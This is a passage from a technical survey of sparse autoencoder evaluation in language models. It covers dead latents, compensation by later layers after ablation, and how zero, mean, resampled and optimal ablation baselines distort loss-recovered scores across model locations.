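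The compression by $W_O$ affects the attention SAEs for Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, but not those in Gemma Scope, which reconstruct $z$.

### Dead latents and unequal budgets

Low-rank activations lead to more dead latents in SAEs, which Wang and colleagues define as latents that never activate over 10 million tokens. In the Llama Scope collection, dead latents were most common at the locations with low effective rank, which were the attention output at every layer and the MLP output at the last two layers. Wang and colleagues then trained their own SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, and the table shows the results for those with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 64.

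| Layer | Attention output: effective rank | Attention output: dead latents | Residual stream: effective rank | Residual stream: dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,351 | 75.7% | 3,664 | 0.06% |
| 15 | 2,506 | 54.7% | 3,611 | 8.0% |
| 23 | 2,654 | 56.7% | 3,634 | 0.09% |

Wang and colleagues think the cause is random initialization. Before training, the latents point in random directions across all 4,096 dimensions, but the activations mostly stay within a smaller subspace. These SAEs keep only the strongest latents for each token. A latent that points largely outside the subspace responds weakly, so the SAE rarely selects it and training rarely improves it.

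One remedy for dead latents is to project the starting directions onto the 768 directions with the largest singular values. In an attention SAE with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50, this reduced the number of dead latents from about 16,100 to 4. In SAEs with a million latents, the projection alone left many latents dead, but combining it with SparseAdam, an optimiser that updates a latent only when it is active, reduced the share of dead latents from 87 percent to under 1 percent. The projection helped little when training began with a high L0 and lowered it gradually, or when the SAE was on the residual stream.

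Low rank can't fully explain dead latents. In the residual-stream SAEs with an L0 of 32, 46 percent of latents were dead at layer 15 and 0.3 percent at layer 23, although the two layers have almost the same effective rank. Wang and colleagues leave open whether low rank causes dead latents.

SAEs of equal width can have very different numbers of working latents, because some latents are dead. With 65,536 latents and an L0 of 64, the attention SAE at layer 15 has about 21,300 working latents and the residual-stream SAE has about 53,200. Quadrupling the width from 16,384 to 65,536 latents multiplied the number of working latents by 3.3 at the residual stream but only by 2.2 at the attention output.

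The same L0 can also cover a smaller share of the active features at one location than at another. Kissane and colleagues point out that more features are probably active in the residual stream than in an attention head. Suppose each of ten sublayers writes 10 features for a token and all 100 persist in the stream. An SAE with an L0 of 50 could then represent every feature in one sublayer's output but only half of those in the stream.

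Using the same L0 and width at every location does not give each location an equal budget. Equal width favours the residual stream, which has more working latents, and equal L0 favours the sublayer outputs, which probably have fewer features to represent. But the effect on damage seems small compared with the gaps between locations. Reviving almost half of the dictionary in the attention SAE at layer 15 lowered the normalised squared error only from 0.334 to 0.317 and delta loss from 0.0084 to 0.0078 nats.

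These delta losses also help with a question that Llama Scope left open, because they suggest that Llama 3.1 follows the Gemma order for attention and the residual stream at this layer. Llama Scope's wider residual-stream SAE, at the same layer and a similar L0, raises the loss by 0.162 nats, 19 times as much as the attention SAE, even though the attention SAE is narrower and half of its latents are dead. The two SAEs come from different training runs, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

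Wang and colleagues also trained attention SAEs on Qwen3-8B. Even without the special initialisation, these SAEs raised the loss by 0.0030 nats at layer 8 and 0.0013 at layer 26. Since well-trained attention SAEs do so little damage here, it seems unlikely that they would do the most damage in the smaller Qwen3 models, so poor training or a normalised metric is a more likely explanation for the unusual order in those models. Comparable residual-stream SAEs on Qwen3-8B would settle the question.

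### Error by token position

The amount of information at a location also changes over the course of a text. The squared error of SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B rises steeply over the first few tokens, then levels off for attention SAEs and falls slightly for MLP SAEs. For residual-stream SAEs, it keeps rising for longer and levels off more gradually. Lieberum and colleagues found similar curves in other models and layers.

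They speculate that attention does more once there is substantial context to draw on, while MLPs mostly do local work that needs little context, such as recognising short word sequences. The stream's curve fits this, because the stream contains contributions from both. But these curves show squared error without dividing by the variance at each position. The activations might vary more at later tokens, and then the error would rise even if the SAE captured the same share of their variance.

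Delta loss was too noisy to show a clear trend. It seemed slightly lower for the first few tokens, mainly at the residual stream.

### Removing whole sublayers

Researchers have removed whole attention and MLP sublayers to reduce the compute needed to run models, which also tests the sublayers' importance without involving an SAE. Removing attention usually does much less harm. In *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024), removing a third of the attention sublayers from Llama 2 lowered performance by 1.8 percent, compared with 13.1 percent for a third of the MLP sublayers.

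*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) cites similar results for Mistral 7B. The full model's average accuracy is 0.703. It falls to 0.697 without eight of the 32 attention sublayers, and to 0.534 without eight MLP sublayers.

But Tropeano and colleagues start by removing the attention sublayers whose output is most similar in direction to their input, so their results show that some attention sublayers are dispensable, not that a typical one is. The first attention sublayer matters much more than later ones. *First Attentions Last* (2025) reports that removing it from Llama 2 7B raises perplexity to 34.37, compared with 7.39 for later ones. The paper's explanation is that the residual stream soon accumulates enough from earlier attention sublayers that the next MLP hardly depends on the latest one.

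*Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) found a similar effect of depth. Changing what the model stored about earlier tokens had much less effect in the top 30 to 50 percent of layers, and in some cases removing attention from the top 30 percent also did little harm.

Removing an attention sublayer and removing an MLP sublayer aren't equal cuts, either. In the models that *Efficient LLMs with AMP* (2025) examines, attention has about 33 percent of a layer's parameters and the MLP about 67 percent. Shrinking Llama 2 7B by 30 percent through attention alone requires removing 30 of the 32 heads in every layer. In one comparison, pruning only attention heads lowered average accuracy across several benchmarks by 23.4 percentage points relative to pruning both parts, while pruning only MLP neurons lowered it by 4.1 points. So removing a whole MLP sublayer hurts accuracy more than removing a whole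 attention sublayer, but when the number of parameters removed is the same, pruning attention heads hurts more.

Models can do without some attention sublayers but not all of them. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has six ordinary attention sublayers and 18 that use linear attention, a form that requires less computation. Removing the six ordinary sublayers reduced the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 0.489 to 0.214. Removing the 18 linear ones reduced it to 0.250, the score expected from guessing. In both cases, the score on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 0.350 to zero.

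The result also depends on the task. Language models adapted for document retrieval need attention more than models that generate text do. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that some retrieval models lost the ability to tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones when attention sublayers were removed, but largely kept it when some MLPs were removed. These models summarise a whole text in the activation at its last token, so they rely on attention to bring the information there.

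Even on one task, accuracy may not reflect all of the damage. When Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 attention sublayers from five models, accuracy often held up while calibration and the faithfulness of explanations got worse. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and faithfulness here means how well an explanation identifies the words that the model's prediction depends on.

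### When later layers compensate

A sublayer can also look unimportant because later layers make up for its absence. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,209 factual prompts. They first calculated each sublayer's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer if nothing else changes. Then they replaced the sublayer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers respond.

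The logit often fell by less than the direct effect. For sublayers in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70 percent of what the replacement had removed. At layer 23 of 32, this compensation explained 92 percent of the variance in how later layers changed. Part of the compensation came from later attention sublayers that contributed more, and the rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit and now lowered it less.

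Compensation by later layers can reverse the ranking of two sublayers by importance. Suppose sublayer A adds 2 to the right answer's logit, and later layers restore 70 percent of that when A is missing. Removing A then lowers the logit by 0.6. If sublayer B adds 1 and nothing compensates for its absence, removing B lowers the logit by 1. Ablation therefore ranks B above A, although A contributes twice as much in the intact model.

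Compensation also occurs for single attention heads on ordinary text, as Rushing and Nanda found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). It was incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that they doubted it had a single cause. They attribute perhaps 30 percent of it to normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ is the divisor before removal and $S'$ the one after, the logit changes by

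$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. If removing the head shortens the stream enough to make $S/S'$ equal to 1.02, the logit falls by only 0.31. A 2 percent change in length hides almost 40 percent of the head's contribution.

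Some of the compensation comes from heads that do almost nothing until others fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied an example in GPT-2 small. The model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone, and should continue with "Mary". Three heads are mainly responsible for writing the name. The margin between the two names' logits is originally 2.57, and removing these heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads take over. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

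Gong and colleagues prove that no measurement on single components of the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They instead measure how much a head's effect grows after they remove the main heads. This ranks a true backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that uses only the intact model.

The size of the disturbance doesn't explain which heads respond. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the method no longer identified the backups. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* reaches the same conclusion for an image model by replacing a block's output with meaningless vectors the same size as the ablation.

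Ahmad and colleagues explain apparent repair differently, without requiring any component to switch on. In their true-or-false task, some neurons and other components always oppose the verdict, in proportion to the strength of the neurons that carry it. When the verdict neurons become inactive, the opposition disappears too, which looks like repair. They changed the strength of the verdict neurons in steps and found that 68 of 81 downstream components responded linearly. Of these, 52 opposed the verdict and 16 supported it. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the response, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for attention heads.

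The two accounts have different implications for where information is. If a backup takes over, the model has a second way to get the answer, and the small damage hides what the removed component contributed. If an opposing component relaxes, there may be no second copy of the information. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to a margin and its opponents subtract 4 in response. Removing the neuron also removes their opposition, so the margin falls by 6. This is the neuron's net contribution, which the direct effect of 10 overstates.

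### Does more damage mean more information?

The residual stream is by construction the sum of all earlier contributions, so destroying it does great harm whether or not it is compact, readable or rich in detail. The damage is therefore not evidence of how much information the stream contains. If a model's later layers used only one number from the stream, removing the whole stream would be just as harmful as removing that number.

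In one sense the stream does hold at least as much information as a sublayer's output, but this too follows from the architecture. Attention and MLP sublayers compute their outputs from the streams that enter them, so they can't add facts about the text that are missing from all of those streams. Attention can, however, give a single token's stream information from earlier tokens that it didn't already have. A later sublayer can also cancel what an earlier one wrote, so the stream, as the sum of all contributions, isn't a complete record of them.

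Little damage is equally poor evidence that a location holds little information. Removing the three name-writing heads in GPT-2 small does little harm unless their backup heads are removed too. Similarly, models can lose several attention sublayers with hardly any effect on accuracy, but they fail when they lose all of them. Measuring what a group of sublayers contributes therefore requires removing them together as well as one at a time.

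Compensation by later layers doesn't explain the whole gap between SAEs at different locations. Later layers compensate equally for the same error whether it arose at the MLP output or in the residual stream. Redundancy can contribute to the gap only if the errors differ, for example if a residual-stream SAE loses both copies of a fact while an MLP SAE loses only one.

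## Ablation baselines and the loss-recovered score

A delta loss of 0.2 nats is hard to judge without knowing how much the model could have lost. The loss-recovered score therefore compares it with the damage from removing the activation altogether:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L}{L_{\text{abl}} - L}$$

Here $L$ and $L_{\text{SAE}}$ are the losses before and after splicing, and $L_{\text{abl}}$ is the loss when an ablation baseline, usually zero, replaces the activation. An SAE scores 0 if it raises the loss as much as the baseline does.

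The denominator comes from an ablation experiment, so compensation by later layers affects the score. Suppose removing a sublayer would raise the loss by 0.10 nats without compensation, but later layers offset 70 percent of that increase, so the measured rise is 0.03 nats. An SAE with a delta loss of 0.003 nats then scores 90 percent instead of 97 percent.

### From one MLP layer to every location

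The usual reference for the score is Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), which describes SAEs trained on the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Replacing those activations with the main SAE's reconstruction increased the loss 21 percent as much as setting them to zero, so the SAE recovered 79 percent of the loss. That SAE had 4,096 latents, and one with 131,072 recovered 94.5 percent.

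Zero is a sensible baseline in that model. Setting the neurons to zero removes what the MLP computes from the text, but the embedding and the attention output reach the final prediction. The weakened model still works, so the rise in loss is a fair estimate of what the MLP contributes.

Even so, Bricken and colleagues warned against relying on the percentage. They expected a long tail of rare features, so each further percent would take more latents than the last. They also doubted that every latent had a single meaning. If some had several, the researchers understood less than the 79 percent they recovered.

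Rajamanoharan and colleagues then applied the same formula to the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output of much deeper models. Zeroing one sublayer's output in these models still removes a single component, but zeroing the residual stream deletes everything the model has computed about the text so far.

### How the score reverses a ranking

The table shows the calculation for the three Gated SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, whose delta losses differ by a factor of almost 90. The original model's loss is 2.5426 nats.

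| | Residual stream | MLP output | Attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after splicing | 2.7775 | 2.5583 | 2.5453 |
| Delta loss | 0.2349 | 0.0157 | 0.0027 |
| Loss after zeroing | 19.5891 | 2.6881 | 2.5726 |
| Rise from zeroing | 17.0465 | 0.1455 | 0.0300 |
| Loss recovered | 98.6% | 89.2% | 91.0% |

The residual-stream SAE does by far the most damage and gets the best score. In general, location A scores higher than location B whenever

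$$\frac{\Delta L_A}{\Delta L_B} < \frac{L_{\text{abl},A} - L}{L_{\text{abl},B} - L}.$$

For the stream and the MLP output, the left side is 15 and the right side is 117. To score as low as the MLP SAE, the stream SAE would have to raise the loss by 1.84 nats, which would cut the geometric mean probability of the correct tokens by 84 percent.

A crude stream SAE scores higher than a good MLP SAE on this measure. At the same layer, a stream SAE with only 8.2 active latents per token raises the loss by 0.657 nats and scores 96.2 percent. An MLP SAE with 111 active latents raises it by 0.010 nats and scores 93.3 percent.

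The score is also unreliable for comparing layers. A residual-stream SAE at layer 6 that raises the loss by 0.031 nats and one at layer 13 that raises it by 0.064 nats both score 99.77 percent, because zeroing does about twice as much damage at layer 13. The last MLP, at layer 27, is a more extreme case. An SAE there with an L0 of 59.3 scores 99.1 percent, while an MLP SAE at layer 20 with an L0 of 53.5 scores only 91.0 percent, even though the layer 27 SAE raises the loss 17 times as much (0.220 nats versus 0.013).

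### What zeroing does to the model

These reversals come from the denominators, which vary enormously. The table gives the loss of Gemma-7B after zeroing each location.

| Layer | Residual stream | MLP output | Attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16.15 | 2.776 | 2.730 |
| 13 | 30.36 | 2.588 | 2.557 |
| 20 | 19.59 | 2.688 | 2.573 |
| 27 | 12.45 | 26.11 | 3.082 |

Zeroing the residual stream at layer 27 gives a loss of 12.45 nats, the same as uniform guessing, and zeroing it at earlier layers is worse than guessing. After layer 13 the loss is 30.36 nats, so the model must be assigning high probability to the wrong tokens.

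Gemma-7B's sublayers have no bias terms, so they turn a zero input into a zero output. Zeroing the stream at every token would therefore keep it at zero until the end, and the loss would be 12.45 nats whichever layer we zeroed. The earlier losses are higher, which suggests that the ablation left some activations intact, most likely those at the start-of-text token, which later attention sublayers could still read. If so, "set the stream to zero" is an incomplete description of the baseline, because the result depends heavily on which tokens are zeroed.

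A baseline that is worse than uniform guessing inflates the score. Suppose an approximation of the stream after layer 13 were so poor that the model guessed uniformly. The delta loss would be 9.91 nats, but the approximation would still recover 64 percent of the loss. The same failure would score 42 percent after layer 20 and 0 after layer 27.

Pythia-2.8B has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly gives a loss of about 10.8 nats. Zeroing its residual stream gives a loss of 13.04 nats at layer 4, 10.66 at layer 12, 11.68 at layer 16, 10.46 at layer 20 and 27.87 at layer 28. This baseline is therefore slightly better than uniform guessing at layers 12 and 20, and much worse at layer 28.

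Zero is also arbitrary as a point in the space of activations. If $\mu$ is the average activation and $V$ the variance, replacing every activation with zero produces a mean squared error of

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x\rVert^2 = V + \lVert \mu \rVert^2.$$

In the earlier example with four tokens, the variance is 4 and the zero baseline's error is 9, so its FVU is 2.25. Adding 100 to the first entry of every activation raises the FVU to about 2,600. A large average activation makes zero a more destructive replacement without adding any information about the text.

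An SAE can avoid this part of the damage with its bias alone. At the MLP output of layer 6, one of the conventional SAEs has an L0 of 0.2, so it returns the same vector, its bias, for most tokens. It has learned almost nothing about the differences between tokens, yet it recovers 42 percent of the loss.

### The dispute over the zero baseline

Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced their work in April 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. In the comments, Leo Gao, who was working on SAEs at OpenAI, asked why zero should be the most relevant baseline. In Gao's experiments, zeroing destroyed the model's predictions, so recovering 90 percent of the loss might not mean much. Gao guessed that GPT-2 would recover 90 percent of GPT-4's loss by this measure, though it has only a tiny fraction of GPT-4's abilities.

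In Gemma, for example, a score of 90 percent for the residual stream at layer 20 corresponds to a rise in loss from 2.54 to 4.25 nats. The geometric mean probability of the correct tokens would fall from 7.9 to 1.4 percent.

Neel Nanda, one of the paper's authors, agreed that the zero baseline was "pretty sketchy" and preferred the mean, especially for the residual stream, while expressing doubts about that too. But Nanda argued that the choice didn't matter for the paper, which compares Gated SAEs with conventional ones. At a single location, the score has the same denominator for both kinds, so it only rescales the delta loss.

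This argument is correct as long as the model, the text and the location are the same and the denominator is positive. The score then falls as delta loss rises, so it ranks SAEs exactly as delta loss does. But it can still make a large difference look small. At the residual stream of layer 20, the Gated SAE in the table scores 98.6 percent and a conventional SAE with a similar L0 scores 97.2 percent, although the conventional SAE's delta loss is twice as large.

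The argument also fails when someone averages scores over locations. Suppose method A raises the loss by 0.10 nats at the stream and 0.006 at the attention output, while method B raises it by 0.30 and 0.003. If the denominators are 17 nats at the stream and 0.03 at the attention output, method A scores 99.4 and 80 percent, and method B scores 98.2 and 90 percent. The averages are 89.7 percent for A and 94.1 percent for B. Method B has the higher average because its loss increase is 0.003 nats smaller at the attention output, even though it is 0.2 nats larger at the stream.

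Arthur Conmy, a co-author, gave two reasons for using zero. It kept the results comparable with Anthropic's earlier work, and it was easier to explain than the mean, because using a mean requires saying where it comes from. Conmy added that the revised paper would list all the raw losses so that readers could rescale them as they liked. Those losses make it possible to recalculate the scores here.

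Gao suggested measuring the damage by how much less training compute a model with the same loss would need. Conmy objected that this wouldn't transfer well between locations, because splicing does little damage at attention outputs, more at MLP outputs and the most at the residual stream. Gao replied that any measure based on reconstruction would have this problem, since some parts of the model hold more important information than others. Conmy accepted that the compute measure could be rescaled for each location, just as delta loss is.

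The rescaled score measures the share of a location's contribution that the SAE preserves, but it doesn't remove the difference in importance between locations. The MLP SAE at layer 20 loses about 11 percent of what that MLP contributes, and the stream SAE loses 1.4 percent of what the whole stream contributes. Both figures are correct, but neither shows which SAE harms the model more.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues later published this objection in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Zeroing the residual stream causes such a high loss that even a very poor explanation of the model's behaviour can score well. For example, their SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream recovers 98.2 percent of the loss, yet GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

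### Mean ablation

Mean ablation replaces each activation with the average $\mu$. With this baseline, the score measures how much the SAE preserves of the loss reduction that comes from differences between tokens, and an SAE no longer gets credit for its bias. The FVU uses the same baseline, so this score is its natural counterpart.

We can estimate how much this changes the score at the MLP output of layer 6. The SAE with an L0 of 0.2 is close to mean ablation, and it raises the loss by 0.135 nats, while zeroing raises it by 0.234. The Gated SAE with an L0 of 45.2 raises the loss by 0.025 nats, so it recovers 89 percent of the loss relative to zeroing but only about 81 percent relative to the nearly constant output of the first SAE.

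Conmy's point about where the mean comes from raises a practical difficulty. A mean taken over a broad collection of text contains almost no information about the text being tested. A mean taken over only the test text can reveal its language or subject, which makes the baseline less harmful and lowers the score. Taking a separate mean at each position in a text preserves information about position.

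Massive activations on the first token matter here too, because they can shift the mean. Suppose the other tokens' activations average zero and are typically 10 units from zero, while the first token's activation is 1,000 units from zero. Including the first token moves the mean by only 1 unit in texts of 1,000 tokens, but by almost 16 units in texts of 64 tokens, the length that Gao and colleagues used, which is more than a typical activation's distance from zero.

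The score also depends on whether the ablation replaces the first token's activation. Replacing it removes the massive activation, which models rely on. The denominator may then be large mainly because of that one token, even if the average excludes it.

### Resampled ablation

Another option is to replace the activation with one from a different input, as McGrath and colleagues did when they measured compensation by later layers. The score then measures how much it helps to have the activation from this text rather than from another. Unlike zero or the mean, the replacement is a vector the model actually produces, so later layers receive the kind of input they learned to handle.

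But a resampled activation contains false information, which can do more harm than no information. Suppose a model must predict one of two equally common tokens and gives the right one a probability of 0.9. Its loss is 0.105 nats. With no information, it would give each token a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.693. If its activation came from a random input, it would give the right token a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half, for an average loss of 1.204. An SAE with a delta loss of 0.2 nats therefore recovers 66 percent of the loss if the baseline is no information, but 82 percent if the baseline is resampling.

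Resampling also has a larger squared error than mean ablation. The squared distance between two independently chosen activations is $2V$ on average, so resampling has an FVU of 2, while mean ablation has an FVU of 1.

The result of resampling also depends on where the replacement activations come from. If we take them all from one other text, later layers receive activations that are consistent with each other but belong to the wrong text. If we choose a new source for each token, the activations no longer fit together. The loss depends on the draw in both cases, so we need to average over many draws.

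### Optimal ablation

Optimal ablation replaces the activation with the constant vector that gives the lowest loss. The score then measures how much of the location's benefit the SAE preserves, relative to the best the rest of the model can do without information from that location. Zero and the mean are also constants, so neither can give a lower loss. If the optimal constant still increases the loss, optimal ablation therefore gives the smallest denominator of the three baselines and the lowest score.

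The disadvantage is that each location needs its own trained constant vector. The training text must also differ from the test text, or the vector might suit the test text unusually well.

None of these baselines would stop the residual stream from scoring too well. If we replace the stream at every token with the same vector, later layers get no information about the text, and the model makes the same prediction everywhere. The best single prediction gives each token a probability equal to its frequency. Suppose that prediction has a loss of 7 nats on the text used for Gemma-7B. Then no constant could bring the denominator below 4.46 nats, and the stream SAE at layer 20 would score at least 94.7 percent. The MLP SAE scored 89.2 percent with zero ablation, and optimal ablation could only lower that, so the ranking would still be reversed.

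Because the stream is a bottleneck and a sublayer's output isn't, a gentler constant makes the denominators less extreme but can't make them equal.

### Small and negative denominators

At many attention outputs, zeroing hardly changes the loss, so the denominator is close to zero and tiny differences in delta loss have a large effect on the score. At layer 13 of Gemma-7B the denominator is 0.014 nats. Two attention SAEs there, with L0s of 13.2 and 28.1, score 76.6 and 63.8 percent, although their delta losses differ by 0.0018 nats.

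At layer 28 of Pythia-2.8B, the denominator for the attention output is 0.006 nats, so a change of 0.001 nats moves the score by 16 percentage points. Scores can also be negative. At layer 16 of the same model, a conventional attention SAE with an L0 of 0.3 scores −3.5 percent because its loss is 0.0012 nats higher than the loss from replacing the attention output with zeros.

Loss-recovered scores exceed 100 percent at the attention output of Gemma-7B's layer 27, because splicing in the SAE's reconstruction improves the model's predictions on this text. The Gated SAE with an L0 of 26.2 scores 104 percent, and a conventional SAE with an L0 of 9.7 scores 127 percent.

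Replacing the output at this location with its mean lowers the loss, but zero ablation raises it by 0.539 nats because it removes the average activation. That increase is a large enough denominator for the loss-recovered score, so the zero-ablation result alone doesn't show how unusual the location is. An SAE can score more than 100 percent just by supplying the average activation. The conventional SAE whose L0 rounds to zero does nearly that and scores 121 percent.

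Mean ablation would make the score meaningless here. Using that near-constant SAE to approximate the mean gives a denominator of −0.114 nats. The SAE with an L0 of 9.7 has the lowest loss but would score −28 percent, while an SAE that raised the loss by 0.05 nats would score 144 percent. Optimal ablation has the same problem, since the best constant must lower the loss at least as much as the mean does.

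### Scores based on KL divergence

Replacing the loss with KL divergence solves the problem of negative denominators. The KL score, as *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) defines it, is

$$\text{KL score} = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q_{\text{SAE}})}{\text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q_{\text{zero}})},$$

where the two $q$'s are the model's next-token distributions after splicing and after zeroing. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) takes this formula from SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs. Neither KL divergence can be negative, so the score can't exceed 1, even at layer 27 of Gemma-7B.

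The KL score still uses zero ablation, so it can still reverse a ranking. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, ran the SAEBench tests at all three locations in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, after pruning the model by setting half of its weights to zero. The table shows their results for Gemma Scope SAEs with a quarter of their weights also pruned. The row for zeroing is calculated from the two rows above it.

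| | Residual stream | MLP output | Attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence after splicing | 0.112 | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| KL score | 0.989 | 0.714 | 0.821 |
| KL divergence after zeroing | about 10 | about 0.05 | about 0.04 |
| Cross-entropy score | 0.990 | 0.667 | 1.000 |
| Variance explained | 0.867 | 0.633 | 0.793 |

The residual-stream SAE changes the model's predictions 14 times as much as the attention SAE does, but has the highest KL score. The unpruned Gemma Scope SAEs rank in the same order. However, the model's loss without splicing was 5.06 nats in the MLP test for those SAEs and 3.12 in the other two tests, so the MLP test was apparently run under different conditions.

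The cross-entropy score is the same as loss recovered, and its values for the two sublayers show how unreliable it is when the denominator is small. The attention SAE has a perfect score, although it misses a fifth of the variance and changes the model's predictions. The likely reason is rounding. All the losses behind this part of the table are multiples of 1/64 of a nat, which is the spacing between numbers from 2 to 4 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. At the MLP output, splicing raises the loss by one such step and the score is 0.667, so zeroing must raise it by three steps. The attention results imply that zeroing attention also raises the loss by three steps. At both sublayers, an SAE that did no more harm than zeroing could therefore only score 0, 0.333, 0.667 or 1. At the residual stream, zeroing raises the loss by hundreds of steps, so the rounding hardly matters.

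### Current practice

Zero ablation remains the standard baseline. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses loss recovered with zero ablation as one of eight measures. The others cover properties such as whether individual latents match known concepts and whether people could understand them.

Their own suite of more than 200 SAEs covers only the residual stream, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Because each model has only one location, Nanda's argument applies, and the score ranks each model's SAEs correctly. Problems arise when others run the same code at several locations and put the results in one table.

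Karvonen and colleagues don't treat a good score as enough to show that an SAE is good. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested dictionaries at once, are slightly worse than other types at reconstruction but much better at keeping separate concepts in separate latents. Karvonen and colleagues also recommend comparing SAEs at several L0 values between 20 and 200, because many of the measures depend strongly on L0.

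Another reason for caution is that an SAE can score highly even when its decoder vectors have barely moved from their random starting points. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies SAEBench's cross-entropy and KL measures to SAEs whose decoder vectors could move only slightly during training. These SAEs closely matched fully trained ones and sometimes did better. Shi and colleagues make the same point in their survey.

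The normalisation may explain part of such a close match if the SAEs read the residual stream. An SAE's delta loss there can double while its score falls by little more than one percentage point, so two SAEs with almost the same score might differ considerably in delta loss. Comparing the raw losses would show whether they do.

Other recent work keeps the zero baseline. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes calculating loss recovered from three runs of the model, using the original activations, the reconstructions and zeros. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* uses zeros in the residual stream for both its KL score and its cross-entropy score. The loss score in SAE Lens, a popular library for training and testing SAEs, also uses zeros, according to the blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026).

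The post itself uses a different score with a confusingly similar name, $CE_{\text{rec}}$, which needs no ablation:

$$CE_{\text{rec}} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L}{L}$$

For the Gated SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, this gives 90.8 percent at the residual stream, 99.4 percent at the MLP output and 99.9 percent at the attention output. The order now matches delta loss, because the denominator is the original model's loss, which is the same at every location. The percentages still depend on the text, because the same delta loss gives a lower score on text the model predicts well, where $L$ is small.

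## Comparing explanations that cover different amounts of the model

A residual-stream SAE at layer 20 of Gemma-7B replaces the sum of the embedding and 42 sublayer outputs, while an MLP SAE at the same layer replaces only one of those outputs. No choice of ablation baseline removes this difference, so a fair comparison also has to include coverage, which is how much of the model's computation a replacement accounts for.

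An explanation can cover a model's activations or the computation that produces them. Both SAEs cover only the activations, because the original layers still compute them before each SAE replaces them with approximations.

### One stream SAE or 42 sublayer SAEs

Describing everything that the sublayers have written by the end of layer 20 would take 42 sublayer SAEs. We can roughly estimate how much splicing in all of them would raise the loss. At layers 6, 13 and 20 of Gemma-7B, the Gated SAEs compared earlier raise the loss by an average of 0.017 nats at the MLP output and 0.010 at the attention output. If these layers are typical of the first 21 and the increases add up, replacing all 42 outputs would raise the loss by about 0.57 nats. That is more than twice the 0.235 nats from the single stream SAE, so the ranking of the locations would reverse.

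The size argument predicts something closer to a tie. Suppose each sublayer SAE has the same FVU, the errors $e_i$ average zero and are uncorrelated, and no sublayer reacts to the errors before it. The squared error in the stream is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \sum_i e_i \Big\rVert^2 = \text{FVU} \times \sum_i V_i,$$

where $V_i$ is the variance of the $i$th output. If the outputs are uncorrelated too, their variances add up to the variance of the stream, apart from the embedding. For example, 25 outputs with a variance of 4 each make a stream with a variance of 100. At an FVU of 0.2, each sublayer SAE has a squared error of 0.8, and the 25 errors together come to 20, exactly the error of a stream SAE with the same FVU.

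This is a good reason to compare one stream SAE with all the sublayer SAEs before it, since both then describe nearly the same vector. But the 42 sublayer SAEs would use about 1,500 active latents per token, while the stream SAE uses 29. The two descriptions also serve different purposes. A stream SAE shows what is present at one point in the model, and a feature that several sublayers built up together can appear there as one latent. The sublayer SAEs also show which sublayer wrote what. Someone who only wants to read features at layer 20 doesn't need that information and has no reason to accept the damage from 42 replacements.

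### Why the damages don't simply add up

The estimate of 0.57 nats could be far off, because errors interact. In the quadratic approximation, two errors that reach the same point in the stream do a joint damage of

$$\tfrac12(e_1+e_2)^{\top}H(e_1+e_2) = \tfrac12 e_1^{\top}He_1 + \tfrac12 e_2^{\top}He_2 + e_1^{\top}He_2.$$

Suppose each error alone does 0.1 nats of damage. Together they do 0.4 nats if they are identical and none if they are exactly opposite. They do 0.2 nats only if the last term is zero.

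The second SAE also receives an activation that the first has already changed. It was trained to reconstruct clean activations, so it may reconstruct the altered one badly and compound the error. The errors can also overlap. If SAEs at layers 6 and 12 both drop the same detail, adding their separate damages counts the loss twice, although the model loses the detail only once.

Two errors that are harmless separately can together do harm by pushing an activation off its plateau. But when errors are very damaging separately, their combined damage tends to be less than the sum of the separate damages, because once one error has removed most of the model's ability to predict text, another can remove little more.

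### Replacing several layers at once

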